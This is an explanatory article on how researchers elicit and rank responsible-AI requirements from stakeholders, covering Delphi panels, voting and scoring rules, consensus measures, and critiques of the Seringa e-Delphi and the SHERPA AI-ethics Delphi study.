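# Ranking Responsible-AI Requirements with Surveys, Delphi Panels, Interviews and Focus Groups

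## What is ranked, who is asked and which methods are used

Responsible AI is the practice of designing and running AI systems so that they respect privacy, treat people fairly, work safely and have someone accountable for what they do. Few projects can put every safeguard in place at once, so developers, researchers and public bodies ask stakeholders (the people and groups who build, use, regulate or are affected by a system) which safeguards it should have and which should come first. They use surveys, interviews, focus groups and Delphi panels. A Delphi panel answers anonymous questionnaires over several rounds.

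A hospital installing a system that reads medical images and flags patients who may be ill might want four additions: stronger privacy protection, an explanation with each result, an override that lets a doctor set the result aside, and testing for bias across groups of patients. This year's budget covers only two. The additions can also interfere with each other. Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, point out that extra explanation screens can make a system harder to use, and that a more precise model's reasoning may be harder to trace. When Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute, several described conflicts between privacy and reliability or between fairness and reliability, but they had little to say about how to settle them.

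Engineers alone are a poor source for these rankings. Maalej and colleagues describe a Google model for detecting diabetic eye disease that was very accurate in the laboratory. In Thai hospitals, about a fifth of the images fell short of the quality the developers had assumed, and the system disrupted the nurses' work. Nurses could probably have warned the developers about both problems.

### Values, features and requirements

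Fairness is a value. A way for patients to appeal the system's result is a responsibility feature, meaning a property or function intended to make the system responsible. "The hospital answers every appeal within ten days" is a requirement, meaning a statement specific enough to check. Published lists often mix these levels. For example, the European Commission's expert group on AI calls seven headings, such as transparency and accountability, "requirements", although they are values like fairness.

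People who agree on a value tend to disagree once it becomes a specific requirement. The Australian government's AI ethics principles, which Lu and colleagues used in their interviews, include contestability, the principle that people whom a system significantly affects should have a "timely process" for challenging it. Almost anyone can accept this because "timely" sets no deadline. If a requirement sets the limit at ten days, a patient whose referral depends on the result may want two, and the administrator who has to find a doctor to reread the image may want thirty. They disagree about who should bear the burden, which the principle left open, even though neither has changed their mind about fairness.

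The same is true of accuracy. Stakeholders commonly agree that a system should be as accurate as possible, but Maalej and colleagues want them to also choose a measure and an acceptable level, such as a precision of 80 to 89.9 per cent in the first release and above 90 in the second. For a system that flags patients as ill, precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and recall is the share of ill patients whom the system flags. Making a given model flag more people usually raises recall and lowers precision, so a patient worried about a missed disease and a clinic trying to avoid a queue of healthy people can both rank accuracy first and still want different systems.

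Many projects have no verifiable responsibility requirements to rank. In interviews by Lu and colleagues, teams left these requirements out or stated them only as broad objectives. Asking stakeholders to rank the broad objectives does not solve this problem. If a hospital learns that its patients rank fairness above transparency, it still does not know whether to pay for bias testing or an appeals desk.

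### Eliciting and prioritising

Elicitation means drawing out people's needs, values or judgements. Prioritisation means ordering existing items by a stated criterion. The order can depend on the criterion. Hospital staff, for example, might call bias testing the most important of the four additions and the override the most urgent.

Lu and colleagues counted how many of their 21 interviews touched on each Australian principle. Reliability and safety came up in 19, privacy and security in 17, contestability in 8 and human-centred values in 3. These counts record what technical staff talked about in interviews with a median length of 37 minutes, and are easily mistaken for a ranking of importance. Contestability may have come up seldom because the staff thought it minor, or because few of them had ever been subject to an automated decision. Finding out which would require asking people to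 compare the principles directly, and including patients as well as technical staff.

The four methods differ mainly in who speaks to whom.

In a survey, each respondent answers a questionnaire, usually once, without hearing from the others. Surveys produce mostly counts and ratings, sometimes with short written comments. They can reach thousands of people and, with a suitable sample, describe a whole population, but respondents can rate only what the researchers thought to list.

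An interview is a conversation between one researcher and one participant. In a structured interview the questions and their order are fixed, while in a semi-structured one the researcher can follow up unexpected answers. Researchers then code the transcript, labelling passages by theme so that they can compare participants. Lu and colleagues used the eight Australian principles as their themes and stopped interviewing at saturation, when further interviews added nothing new.

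In a focus group, a moderator brings a few people together and steers their discussion. Their interaction is part of the data. For example, a nurse describes what happens when the system is slow, a patient representative objects, and the nurse qualifies the point. Neither a questionnaire nor a private interview records that exchange. However, the participants' opinions at the end are no longer independent. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) listed three problems with face-to-face groups: dominant individuals, talk that serves private interests instead of the problem, and pressure to conform. The person who talks most sways the group, but Dalkey saw "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge".

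### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, panellists fill in a questionnaire separately. The researchers summarise the answers and show the summary to each panellist, who may then revise their own answers. Panellists communicate only through the researchers. A Delphi study run online is called an e-Delphi.

Current accounts divide the Delphi method into four parts, the first of which is anonymity. Panellists have no direct contact with one another. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, this is meant to keep out prestige and social dominance and to prevent subgroups from forming. In the hospital, a junior nurse could contradict the head of radiology. The head of radiology could also back down without losing face, a benefit that Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) also stress in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and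 Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*.

Repeated rounds let participants change their answers. Published studies typically have two to seven rounds, and Khodyakov and colleagues consider two or three generally sufficient. With further rounds, more participants drop out, and some of those who stay may agree with the majority just to be finished.

Between rounds, panellists receive controlled feedback, so called because the researchers decide what the panel sees. In *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse*, the new questionnaire showed panellists their own previous score for each item, a summary of the comments, the group's median (the middle answer) and its interquartile range (IQR). The IQR is the width of the middle half of the answers, so a small value means that they lie close together.

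The fourth part is the statistical summary: the panel's result is a figure calculated from every member's final answers, and nobody has to sign a joint text. Dalkey, who counted three features by treating the rounds and the feedback as one, saw this as a protection against conformity. Each member's view enters the result even if opinions still differ widely at the end.

In a classical Delphi study, the hospital would begin with an open round, often called Round 0, in which panellists name the safeguards they care about. The researchers turn these into a closed list. In Round 1 everyone rates each item, say from 1 to 9, and gives reasons. Suppose a nurse gives the override a 5. In Round 2 the nurse sees the group median of 8 next to their own rating, along with a comment about a patient the system failed to flag, and can change the rating or keep it. After the last round the researchers apply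 a consensus rule, the threshold at which they count the panel as agreeing.

Many studies called Delphi depart from this. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, a variant common in medicine, replaces the open round with a review of the evidence and adds a face-to-face meeting between two rounds of rating, which gives up part of the anonymity. In a policy Delphi, researchers deliberately recruit people with opposing views and try to map their disagreement. Linstone and Turoff (1975) chose not to open their handbook, *The Delphi Method*, with a detailed definition because at least one of its chapters would violate it. Readers therefore have to check which of the four parts a study kept, since they can't tell from the name alone.

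The researchers who run a Delphi panel have a good deal of power, whatever the variant. The common reasons for failure that Linstone and Turoff list include organisers imposing their own view of the problem through the questionnaire, and ignoring disagreement until the dissenters drop out, which leaves an artificial consensus.

### From bomb estimates to guidelines

Delphi began at RAND, a research organisation set up to advise the US Air Force. The first study asked experts to take the position of a Soviet planner, choose targets in American industry and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that seven experts, four of them economists, started with estimates between 50 and 5,000 bombs and ended, after several rounds, with estimates between 167 and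 360. This convergence does not show whether the experts had moved closer to the truth, and no event ever tested their estimates.

Work on the Delphi method was secret for years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published the first journal account, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and described the aim as the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Linstone and Turoff write that the method became known outside defence through a 1964 RAND report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer on long-range trends in fields such as automation, space and weapons. Its panellists proposed future developments and then estimated the year by which each had an even chance of happening.

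Medical researchers took over the Delphi method in the 1980s and changed its purpose. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* counted 19,831 articles, 65 per cent of them in medical journals. Much of this work asks panels for judgements rather than predictions, such as which treatments suit which patients or, in *Protocol-developing meta-ethnography reporting guidelines (eMERGe)*, which items are important enough to include in a guideline for reporting research. Choosing responsibility features from a long list is the same kind of task. The idea of an expert also widened. Khodyakov and colleagues describe panels that include patients and other laypeople, who know the subject from experience, alongside clinicians and researchers.

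### The usual sequence

Many projects use several of these methods in sequence. Mixed-methods studies, which combine qualitative data such as comments with quantitative data such as ratings, commonly begin with researchers listing candidate features from the literature and existing guidelines. The researchers then hold interviews or focus groups to find features missing from the literature. They merge duplicates, write a draft list and try it out on a few people to catch questions that readers misunderstand. A larger group or a Delphi panel rates the list, often over two or three rounds, and the researchers reword, split or drop items in response to the participants' comments. Finally, they test the product, whether a checklist or a working system, with its intended users.

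Each step limits the next. If no patient is interviewed and nobody else mentions an appeal route, the panel cannot rate one highly unless the questionnaire invites additions. The researchers' wording also affects the results. Maalej and colleagues describe an experiment in which elicitation sessions that used a sustainability vocabulary produced more concrete sustainability requirements than control sessions without it. They recommend the technique for responsible AI, and it may well help people to be specific, but it also means that a list of stakeholders' needs partly reflects the researchers' own vocabulary.

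Maalej and colleagues note that what stakeholders think can differ from what they do. For example, a doctor may rate explanations 9 out of 9 but never open one. Maalej and colleagues would therefore add observation and A/B tests, which give different versions of a system to different users and compare how they behave. Projects that skip this last step lose a check that questionnaires cannot provide.

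### Forecasts and value judgements

A ranking of privacy relative to explanations can't be checked against a known correct answer, but some other Delphi results can. The years named by Gordon and Helmer's panel could later be compared with what happened. When Dalkey tested Delphi on students in 1968, he used questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, so the organisers already had the answers to score against.

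When Dalkey wrote, people were already using Delphi for value judgements, for example by having panellists divide 100 points among an organisation's objectives, and the procedure ran fairly smoothly. But the prevailing opinion was that such judgements are not true or accurate in any clear sense. Dalkey found this paradoxical, because executives who have drawn up a set of objectives would hardly accept that any other set was just as good, and so seem to presume that theirs is in some way correct.

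Dalkey proposed assuming that a correct judgement exists and working out what would follow. Answers should form a reasonable distribution, neither flat nor clustered at the two ends of the scale. They should converge when panellists see feedback, and similar groups should reach similar results. A study can check all of this, but passing shows only that the judgements are stable. Two panels of hospital administrators might both converge on ranking appeals last, but their agreement would give patients no reason to accept the result.

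The first of these tests can mislead in stakeholder studies. If patients rate an appeal route 9 and administrators rate it 2, the answers cluster at both ends of the scale. On Dalkey's assumption, that suggests the panel has nothing to estimate. But the disagreement is probably the most useful thing the hospital could learn from the study, and a median of 5 or 6 would hide it.

The choice of panel therefore matters more when ranking values than when forecasting, because a forecaster who picks the wrong experts will eventually find out. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that Delphi panels are small, seldom random and not representative of a wider population, and that critics find the results sensitive to who takes part. A single rating, such as a 7 for bias testing, often combines a judgement of fact with a judgement of value. A trial could show whether bias testing would reduce missed diagnoses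 among the hospital's minority patients, but how much privacy to give up for that reduction is a question of value.

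## How individual answers become a group ranking

Stakeholders' answers reflect some mixture of fact and value, and researchers have to combine them into a group ranking. The researchers choose both the answer format and the rule for combining the answers. Either choice can change which item ranks first, even if nobody's views change.

Suppose five stakeholders rank the broad headings of safety, privacy, explainability and fairness. Three stakeholders rank them in that order. The other two put privacy first, then explainability, then fairness, and safety last.

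### What each response format shows

Most Delphi studies ask for ratings. Each item gets its own score, so respondents can show that they think an item is unimportant or value two items equally. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, chose ratings partly because an earlier experiment had found them quicker and less demanding than rankings. But respondents can rate every item highly. If all five stakeholders gave all four items an 8 or a 9, a hospital that can afford only two of them would learn very little about which to choose.

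A full ranking forces people to choose, but it doesn't show how strongly they prefer one item to another. Someone who thinks safety matters far more than privacy may give the same ranking as someone who barely prefers it, or someone who thinks none of the items matters much. Rankings also suit only short lists, since few people can rank 60 items carefully.

Choosing the top few is less work, but the number of choices allowed can change which item comes first. If each of the five names one item, safety gets three votes and privacy two. If each names two, privacy gets five votes, safety three and explainability two.

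In pairwise comparison, people see two items at a time and pick one. Each question is simple, but four items make six pairs and 63 items make 1,953, so with long lists each participant usually sees only some of the pairs. The method suits public websites where many visitors cast a few votes each. It can also reveal contradictions that a full ranking cannot record, such as when someone prefers privacy to fairness, fairness to safety and safety to privacy.

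In best–worst choice, people see a small set of items and pick the most and the least important. A simple score for each item is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst. Privacy would score +2, safety +1 (three best, two worst), explainability 0 and fairness −3. For a long list, people need to see several overlapping sets to give more detail about the items in the middle.

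People can show how strongly they feel by dividing 100 points among the items, as some of the panels Dalkey described did. A stakeholder can give privacy 70 points and the other three items 10 each. But one person can change the average a lot. If four people give fairness 10 points and the fifth gives it all 100, its average is 28, more than an equal share of 25, although four of the five consider it minor.

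### One set of rankings, two winners

There are two long-established ways to combine full rankings. Pairwise majority voting compares every pair of items by how many people prefer each one. Safety beats each of privacy, explainability and fairness by three votes to two, so it wins outright.

The Borda count gives each item points for its position in each person's ranking. With four items, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place none. Privacy gets 12 points from two first places and three second places. Safety gets only 9 because, although three people put it first, two put it last.

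| Item | Majority votes won | Borda points | Sum of ranks | Bradley–Terry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 of 3 | 9 | 11 | 25% |
| Privacy | 2 of 3 | 12 | 8 | 55% |
| Explainability | 1 of 3 | 7 | 13 | 16% |
| Fairness | 0 of 3 | 2 | 18 | 4% |

I don't think arithmetic can settle which winner is right.

A majority prefers safety to each of the other requirements, which matters if the hospital can act on only one. If the hospital needs everyone's cooperation, it matters that nobody ranks privacy third or fourth.

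The Borda count has two further weaknesses. First, people can get a result they prefer by misreporting their order. If the two privacy supporters really rank safety second, honest ballots give safety 13 points and privacy 12, but these two people can make privacy win by moving safety to the bottom. Second, the result depends on which other items are on the list. If the researchers remove explainability and fairness, safety beats privacy by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their view of either.

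Majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a nurse ranks privacy, explainability, fairness; a patient ranks explainability, fairness, privacy; and an administrator ranks fairness, privacy, explainability. Two of the three prefer privacy to explainability, two prefer explainability to fairness, and two prefer fairness to privacy. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever item the hospital picks, a majority prefers another. If the hospital holds a vote between two items and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third item wins. The Borda count gives all three items 3 points, so its scores show a tie but not the cycle.

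### Scores from pairwise votes

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise choices into scores. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that the probability of i beating j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

An item with three times the strength of another should therefore win three quarters of their contests. A computer finds the strengths that make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. The five stakeholders' rankings contain 30 pairwise preferences, six from each person. The strengths fitted to these preferences, scaled to total 100 per cent, are 55 for privacy, 25 for safety, 16 for explainability and 4 for fairness.

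These strengths imply that privacy should beat safety about 69 per cent of the time, but privacy lost that vote three to two. The mismatch arises because the model gives each item only one strength, and privacy's is raised by its ten wins out of ten against explainability and fairness. When everyone has judged every pair, the model always puts the items in the Borda order. It is more useful when participants have seen different pairs, because it accounts for the strength of each item's opponents. In the three-person cycle, it gives all the items equal strength, so anyone who sees only the scores would mistake the cycle for indifference.

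### Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures how similar a group's rankings are, from 0 to 1. For m people who rank n items without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

An item's rank sum is the total of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each rank sum and the average rank sum. In the example the rank sums are 11, 8, 13 and 18, with an average of 12.5. The differences are −1.5, −4.5, 0.5 and 5.5, so S is 53, and W is 12 × 53 / (25 × 60), or about 0.42.

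The group is split into two camps. The members of each camp rank the items identically, and the rank correlation between the two camps' lists is slightly negative (−0.2). The W value looks like moderate agreement across the group because W cannot distinguish this split from five people who all differ a little. Tied ranks, which are common in real data, require a corrected formula.

A significance test on W adds little. *Development of the long COVID*, a Delphi study of a quality-of-life questionnaire, reports a W of 0.63 with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value means that this much agreement would be very unlikely if the panellists had ranked at random, but experts in the same field should easily agree more than they would by chance.

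### Consensus rules

Many Delphi studies apply a consensus rule to the ratings and publish the items that pass, without ranking them. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies and found that 81 per cent used percentage agreement, under which an item passes if enough panellists choose certain points on the scale. The usual cut-offs were 70, 75 and 80 per cent, but they ranged from 40 to 100.

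The same cut-off can be strict or lenient depending on the scale. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment that applied a 75 per cent rule to scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, although the rule also counted a different number of points on each scale. Leaving neutral answers out of the total raises the percentage, which makes the cut-off easier to reach.

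Other studies use the IQR. *Omnichannel Strategy and Consumer Behavior in Distribution Channels*, a study of the ophthalmology sector, accepts an IQR of 1 or less on a four-point scale. If such a scale runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement, an item could pass with half the panel choosing 2 (disagree) and half choosing 3 (agree). The IQR also does not show disagreement from a minority of less than a quarter. If 21 clinicians rate an item 9 and six patients rate it 1, the IQR is 0, which looks like perfect consensus. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) simulated panels of 6 to 50 people and found that panel size affected the IQR more than any of the other eight measures tested.

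A rule based on distance from the median counts the answers close to the median, for example within one point. In the panel of clinicians and patients, 78 per cent of the answers are within one point, so the item passes with a threshold of 75 per cent and fails with one of 80. The average distance from the median is 1.8 points, which gives at least some indication of the six patients' answers, which the IQR did not reflect.

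Combining rules does not always make the test stricter. *Entrustment in physician-patient communication* required 80 per cent of the panel to choose the top two points of a five-point scale, a median of at least 4 and an interquartile range of at most 1. Unless the panel is very small, any item that meets the first condition also meets the other two.

Researchers who choose the rule for consensus after seeing the answers can pick one that gives the result they want. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. In 86 of them, the researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those had set a threshold in advance. Seventy of the 100 studies stopped after a fixed number of rounds rather than when the panel reached consensus.

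Current reporting guidance is meant to make these choices visible. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for health researchers that covers the response options, the definition of consensus and the reason for that definition. Niederberger and colleagues developed a similar checklist, DELPHISTAR, for the health and social sciences. In their Delphi study, 95 per cent of the panel wanted researchers to report how they defined and measured consensus. Only 63 per cent wanted a separate item on the type of scale, which was below the 75 per cent threshold, so the final checklist omits it. That is unfortunate, given how much the scale can affect the result. Neither checklist specifies which consensus rule to use.

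### Agreement, importance and stability

A panel can agree completely that something is true and still think it minor. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, asked 12 healthcare students to rate their agreement with eight statements about teamwork and to rank the statements by importance. By the third round, all 12 agreed with the eighth statement, up from two thirds in the first. Its median importance rank was 7 out of 8, the lowest of any statement. The agreement ratings alone would have put it level with the statement the students ranked first.

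Panels can also agree to reject an item. *Important Health Care Components to Promote Sexual and Reproductive Health* defines consensus as at least 80 per cent of the panel leaning the same way, for or against, and at least half giving the same answer. Under such a rule, readers can't tell whether the panel wanted an item just from knowing that it "reached consensus".

Stability means that answers stay much the same from one round to the next. Gattrell and colleagues required at least 80 per cent agreement in two rounds. An item about reporting the role of patients and the public got 87.5 per cent in the first round, 73.1 in the second and 76.0 in the third. With the same threshold but only one round, the item would have counted as consensus. The steering committee later restored it by a unanimous vote, so the published checklist includes an item on which the panel did not reach consensus.

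The percentage who agree with a statement can also change without anyone changing their opinion. In the study by Holey and colleagues, agreement with the third statement went from 58 per cent to 70 and back to 58. Seven students agreed in every round, but two students skipped the second round, and both disagreed with the statement when they returned. A steady group result can also hide changes in individual answers. As a group, the students ranked the seventh statement first in all three rounds, yet the agreement between individual students' first-round and second-round rankings of it was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.31, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance).

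Detecting such changes requires linking each person's answers across rounds. *Potential of Large Language Models in Health Care* sent every item back to the panel, even those that had already passed, and tested whether individuals' scores had shifted.

### An e-Delphi in which 55 of 63 items passed

In *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026) drew up recommendations from the literature for AI systems that use patients' own reports of their health and measurements from devices such as smartwatches. They ran a two-round e-Delphi, with 23 experts in the first round and 27 in the second. Panellists rated their agreement with each item from 1 to 5, and an item passed if at least 80 per cent chose 4 or 5. Of the 63 items, 55 passed.

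This screen removed very few items. On a panel of 27, one vote is worth 3.7 percentage points, and 41 of the 55 items that passed had between 24 and 26 votes. The IQR separates the items even less. It runs from 4 to 5 for 50 of the 55, which is almost inevitable once 80 per cent of the panel has chosen 4 or 5.

The length of the list depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 63 items, 36 would have passed at 90 per cent, 57 at 75 per cent and 62 at 70 per cent. One of the items that failed at 80 per cent would give patients a way to contest AI-generated insights or decisions. It received 19 of 27 votes, enough to pass at 70 per cent. The panel included two patient representatives. Because the survey was fully anonymous, Seringa and colleagues could not check whether professional groups voted differently.

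They suggest that organisations with few resources treat the eight items with 100 per cent agreement as minimum requirements, and those with 92 to 96 per cent as high priorities. This uses agreement to rank importance, but the panel never ranked the items by importance. The order also depends on the statistic. Regular, well-defined audit intervals rank above consent for specific uses of data by agreement (96.3 per cent against 81.5 per cent), but below it by median (4 against 5), because more of the panel strongly agreed with the consent item.

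Wording alone may account for much of the difference between items. Three items call for human oversight in slightly different terms and received 27, 25 and 24 votes. Under the suggested scheme, the first is a minimum requirement, the second is a high priority and the third is neither. Many items, such as regulation that protects patients "without stifling innovation", are also as hard to oppose as the "timely" process in the Australian principles.

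The size of the panel is another reason not to rely on small differences. Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, found that such surveys need 60 to 80 participants for about 80 per cent replicability. The stability of the ratings also cannot be checked, because four people joined in the second round and the survey was anonymous, so a person's answers could not be linked across rounds.

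Other consensus projects have been more selective. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, also used an 80 per cent threshold, but applied it to a yes-or-no vote on including each item. Participants first rated importance on a nine-point scale, and 31 of them then met to discuss the medians, IQRs and comments before voting. They considered 41 candidates, and the final guideline added 14 items. The voters were probably more selective because every item added to a reporting checklist makes work for the people who must complete it. Seringa and colleagues could have introduced a similar constraint by asking their panel which ten of the 55 recommendations a hospital should carry out first.

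## A Delphi study of AI ethics that reached no consensus

A European Delphi study of AI ethics reached no consensus, whereas nearly everything passed in the e-Delphi by Seringa and colleagues. After three rounds, only 37 per cent of respondents had chosen the most popular measure. The study ran from 2019 to 2020 as part of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on AI and big data. In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) write that they had expected at least some areas of general agreement but did not find them. The answers predate the European Commission's 2021 proposal to regulate AI, so the rankings are now mainly of historical interest, but the project published enough detail to show how it arrived at its order of priorities.

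### Recruitment and rounds

The researchers identified 1,200 experts from their own knowledge, web searches and referrals, then invited 231 of them. Half were women, and the list included policymakers, technologists, business people, academics and civil society groups. Most were European. The researchers aimed for 60 participants, according to the project's full account, *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020). This was the low end of the range that Manyara and colleagues later recommended. About 100 experts agreed to take part in the first round, but only 41 responses contained enough to analyse. The second round produced 26 usable responses and the third 43.

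The first round had five open questions. Participants named the three most important ethical or human rights issues, existing ways of addressing them, the pros and cons of those approaches, better proposals, and criteria for choosing between measures. The researchers grouped similar answers and sent out a link to a 14-page summary. The most common issue was lack of transparency (19 mentions), followed by lack of privacy and by bias and discrimination (17 each). Participants mentioned regulation more than any other measure.

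In the second round, participants rated 39 issues and 52 measures on three criteria each, using a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 273 ratings. The estimated time in the invitation was 40 minutes, or less than nine seconds per rating. The round coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody claimed the small shopping voucher that the project offered for completing the round.

The third round took about ten minutes. Participants chose the three most important measures for immediate action from the 15 with the highest second-round averages. The researchers also asked why each choice mattered, who should carry it out and what would show that it had worked.

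### How the criteria shaped the list

Participants rated each issue on reach (how many people it affects), significance (how much it affects individuals) and attention (how likely it is to lead to public debate). Misuse of personal data scored highest on reach (4.27), bias and discrimination on significance (4.40), and the disappearance of jobs on attention (4.00). Bias and discrimination ranked only 22nd on reach.

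The researchers then averaged the three scores, but including attention is hard to justify. Little public debate about a serious issue could be a reason to give it more priority, yet the average gives it less. The panel rated human rights violations in the supply chain above the "awakening" of AI (machine consciousness and superintelligence) on both reach and significance. The awakening of AI still finished ahead overall, by 3.01 to 3.00, because it scored much higher on attention.

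Participants rated the 52 measures on desirability (would you like to have it?), feasibility (is it possible in theory?) and probability (is it likely in reality?). Mean scores were highest for desirability (3.99), followed by feasibility (3.62) and probability (3.21).

Averaging these criteria favoured measures that already existed. One participant commented that a probability of 5 meant such tools were already available. High-level expert groups scored only 3.61 on desirability but came sixth overall because they were rated highly feasible and probable. Public whistleblowing mechanisms scored 4.50 on desirability but missed the top 15.

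| Measure | Desirability | Feasibility | Probability | Average (place) | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for testing AI systems | 4.55 | 3.70 | 3.45 | 3.90 (13) | 16 |
| Frameworks, guidelines and toolkits | 4.20 | 4.21 | 4.00 | 4.14 (4) | 13 |
| Stakeholder dialogue and scrutiny | 4.32 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.88 (15) | 10 |
| International ethical framework | 4.05 | 3.95 | 3.74 | 3.91 (12) | 9 |
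| Tools for certifying datasets | 4.50 | 3.75 | 3.60 | 3.95 (10) | 9 |
| Exchange of best practices | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.43 (2) | 8 |
| More open-source tools | 4.55 | 3.79 | 3.79 | 4.04 (7) | 8 |
| Public commitments by companies | 4.11 | 4.05 | 3.68 | 3.95 (11) | 8 |
| Ethical codes of conduct | 3.85 | 4.21 | 4.26 | 4.11 (5) | 7 |
| Education campaigns | 4.45 | 4.37 | 3.74 | 4.19 (3) | 6 |
| Grievance mechanisms | 4.50 | 4.26 | 3.21 | 3.99 (8) | 5 |
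| High-level expert groups | 3.61 | 4.39 | 4.18 | 4.06 (6) | 5 |
| Investigative journalism | 4.70 | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.48 (1) | 5 |
| Open letters | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 | 3.89 (14) | 4 |
| NGO coalitions | 4.05 | 4.00 | 3.84 | 3.96 (9) | 4 |

Ranking the measures by desirability alone would have replaced seven of the 15 on the shortlist. The new ones would have included whistleblowing mechanisms, tools for detecting synthetic images and text, and better enforcement of human rights law, which would have ranked 15th and been the only regulatory measure.

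The absence of legislation from the shortlist surprised Stahl and colleagues. The rating criteria explain part of it. The researchers had sorted the measures into regulatory, technical and other, and the regulatory ones trailed the "other" group by 0.42 points on desirability and 0.70 on probability. Ranking on desirability alone would therefore have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The wording may also have mattered. In the first round, most participants could write "regulation" and mean whatever version they favoured. In the second, they had to judge 18 particular proposals, including a fund for autonomous robots, alongside items that are hard to oppose, such as the exchange of best practices.

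### Why the published ranking has no exact order

Two items are statistically tied when the gap between their average ratings is smaller than the uncertainty in those averages, so a similar panel could easily reverse their order. Stahl and colleagues calculated confidence intervals of between 0.14 and 0.2 for the second-round ratings, and many items were less than 0.15 apart. They therefore presented groups of items and general trends instead of an exact order.

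The true uncertainty is probably larger. About 20 people rated each measure. If half of them chose 3 on a criterion and half chose 4, the average would be 3.5, with a margin of error of more than 0.2 in either direction. Whole-number ratings with that average can't be any closer together, so the margin can't be smaller. Confidence intervals also assume a random sample, which this panel was not.

However, the study had already relied on an exact order when it picked the top 15. The measures in 8th to 16th place scored within 0.13 points of one another, so the cut-off separated measures that were nearly tied. Stakeholder dialogue took the last place with 3.883, while techniques for explaining the output of AI models were left out with 3.867. If one participant had given the explanation techniques one more point on one criterion, they would have replaced stakeholder dialogue, which finished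 third in the final vote.

The final votes contain ties too. The 43 respondents made 117 choices, as some picked fewer than three. If they had all chosen at random, each measure would have received about eight votes, and most totals would have fallen between 3 and 13. Only testing methods, with 16 votes, clearly exceeded that range. The data therefore support the claim that testing was a popular choice, but provide very little evidence for the order of the other 14 measures.

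### Why the panel did not agree

Participants brainstormed, then rated, then chose, and no question appeared in more than one round. They could read summaries of the earlier rounds, but they couldn't revise an answer after seeing how the group had answered the same question, which is the step meant to bring a Delphi panel closer together. The study therefore can't show that these experts would have failed to converge if they had been able to revise their answers.

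The final question also made consensus very unlikely. Stahl and colleagues give no threshold for consensus, but under a 70 per cent rule at most three of the 15 measures could have passed, and only if most of the panel had chosen the same three. In the second round, by contrast, five measures averaged at least 4.55 on desirability from 20 raters, which required at least 80 per cent of them to choose 4 or 5. All five would have passed under the rule that Seringa and colleagues applied to agreement ratings. The SHERPA panel largely agreed that many measures were desirable but disagreed about which three should come first.

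The panel also changed between rounds. The project invited all 231 experts each time, whether or not they had answered before, and at least 17 of the 43 third-round responses must have come from people without usable second-round ratings. This could help explain why the ranking changed so much between the two rounds. Investigative journalism fell from first place to joint eleventh, testing methods rose from thirteenth to first, and the rank correlation across the 15 measures was slightly negative (about −0.2). The ranking could also have changed because the criterion did, from an average of three scores to importance for immediate action. Neither change explains why votes were so scattered within the third round, when everyone answered the same question.

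Anonymity explains even less of the disagreement, though it prevented the researchers from investigating that disagreement. In the first round's welcome message, they promised each participant a coded identifier that would link their answers across all three rounds, but Stahl and colleagues later reported that the terms of their ethics approval had made this tracking impossible. They could not find out whether individuals had changed their minds, or whether people who worried about privacy preferred different measures from people who worried about jobs.

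Vague items probably did contribute. Santiago and colleagues admit that they could not tell whether participants all understood "stakeholder dialogue and scrutiny" the same way. Two issues on the list, "power relations" and "power asymmetries", had identical descriptions, which accidentally tested how much labels matter. The first averaged below 4 on significance and the second at least 4. Broad wording makes an item easier to approve of but harder to choose over another, because people don't know exactly what they would be getting.

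There was some real disagreement as well. Santiago and colleagues report that pairs of answers were often directly contradictory, and in the first round some participants found ethical toolkits useful while others thought them a confusing hurdle. It is unclear how deep the disagreement went, because the published results give averages without a measure of spread.

### The case for reframing AI ethics

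Stahl and colleagues argue that most work on AI ethics assumes that recognisable technologies cause identifiable problems, which identifiable people can then remedy. They think their panel failed to converge because this assumption is wrong. "AI" covers too many different things, and the problems and remedies depend on one another. For example, a law may rely on technical standards, and the same engineer may build a system, help to write the standard and advise on the law. They suggest treating AI as an ecosystem and asking how to shape it as a whole.

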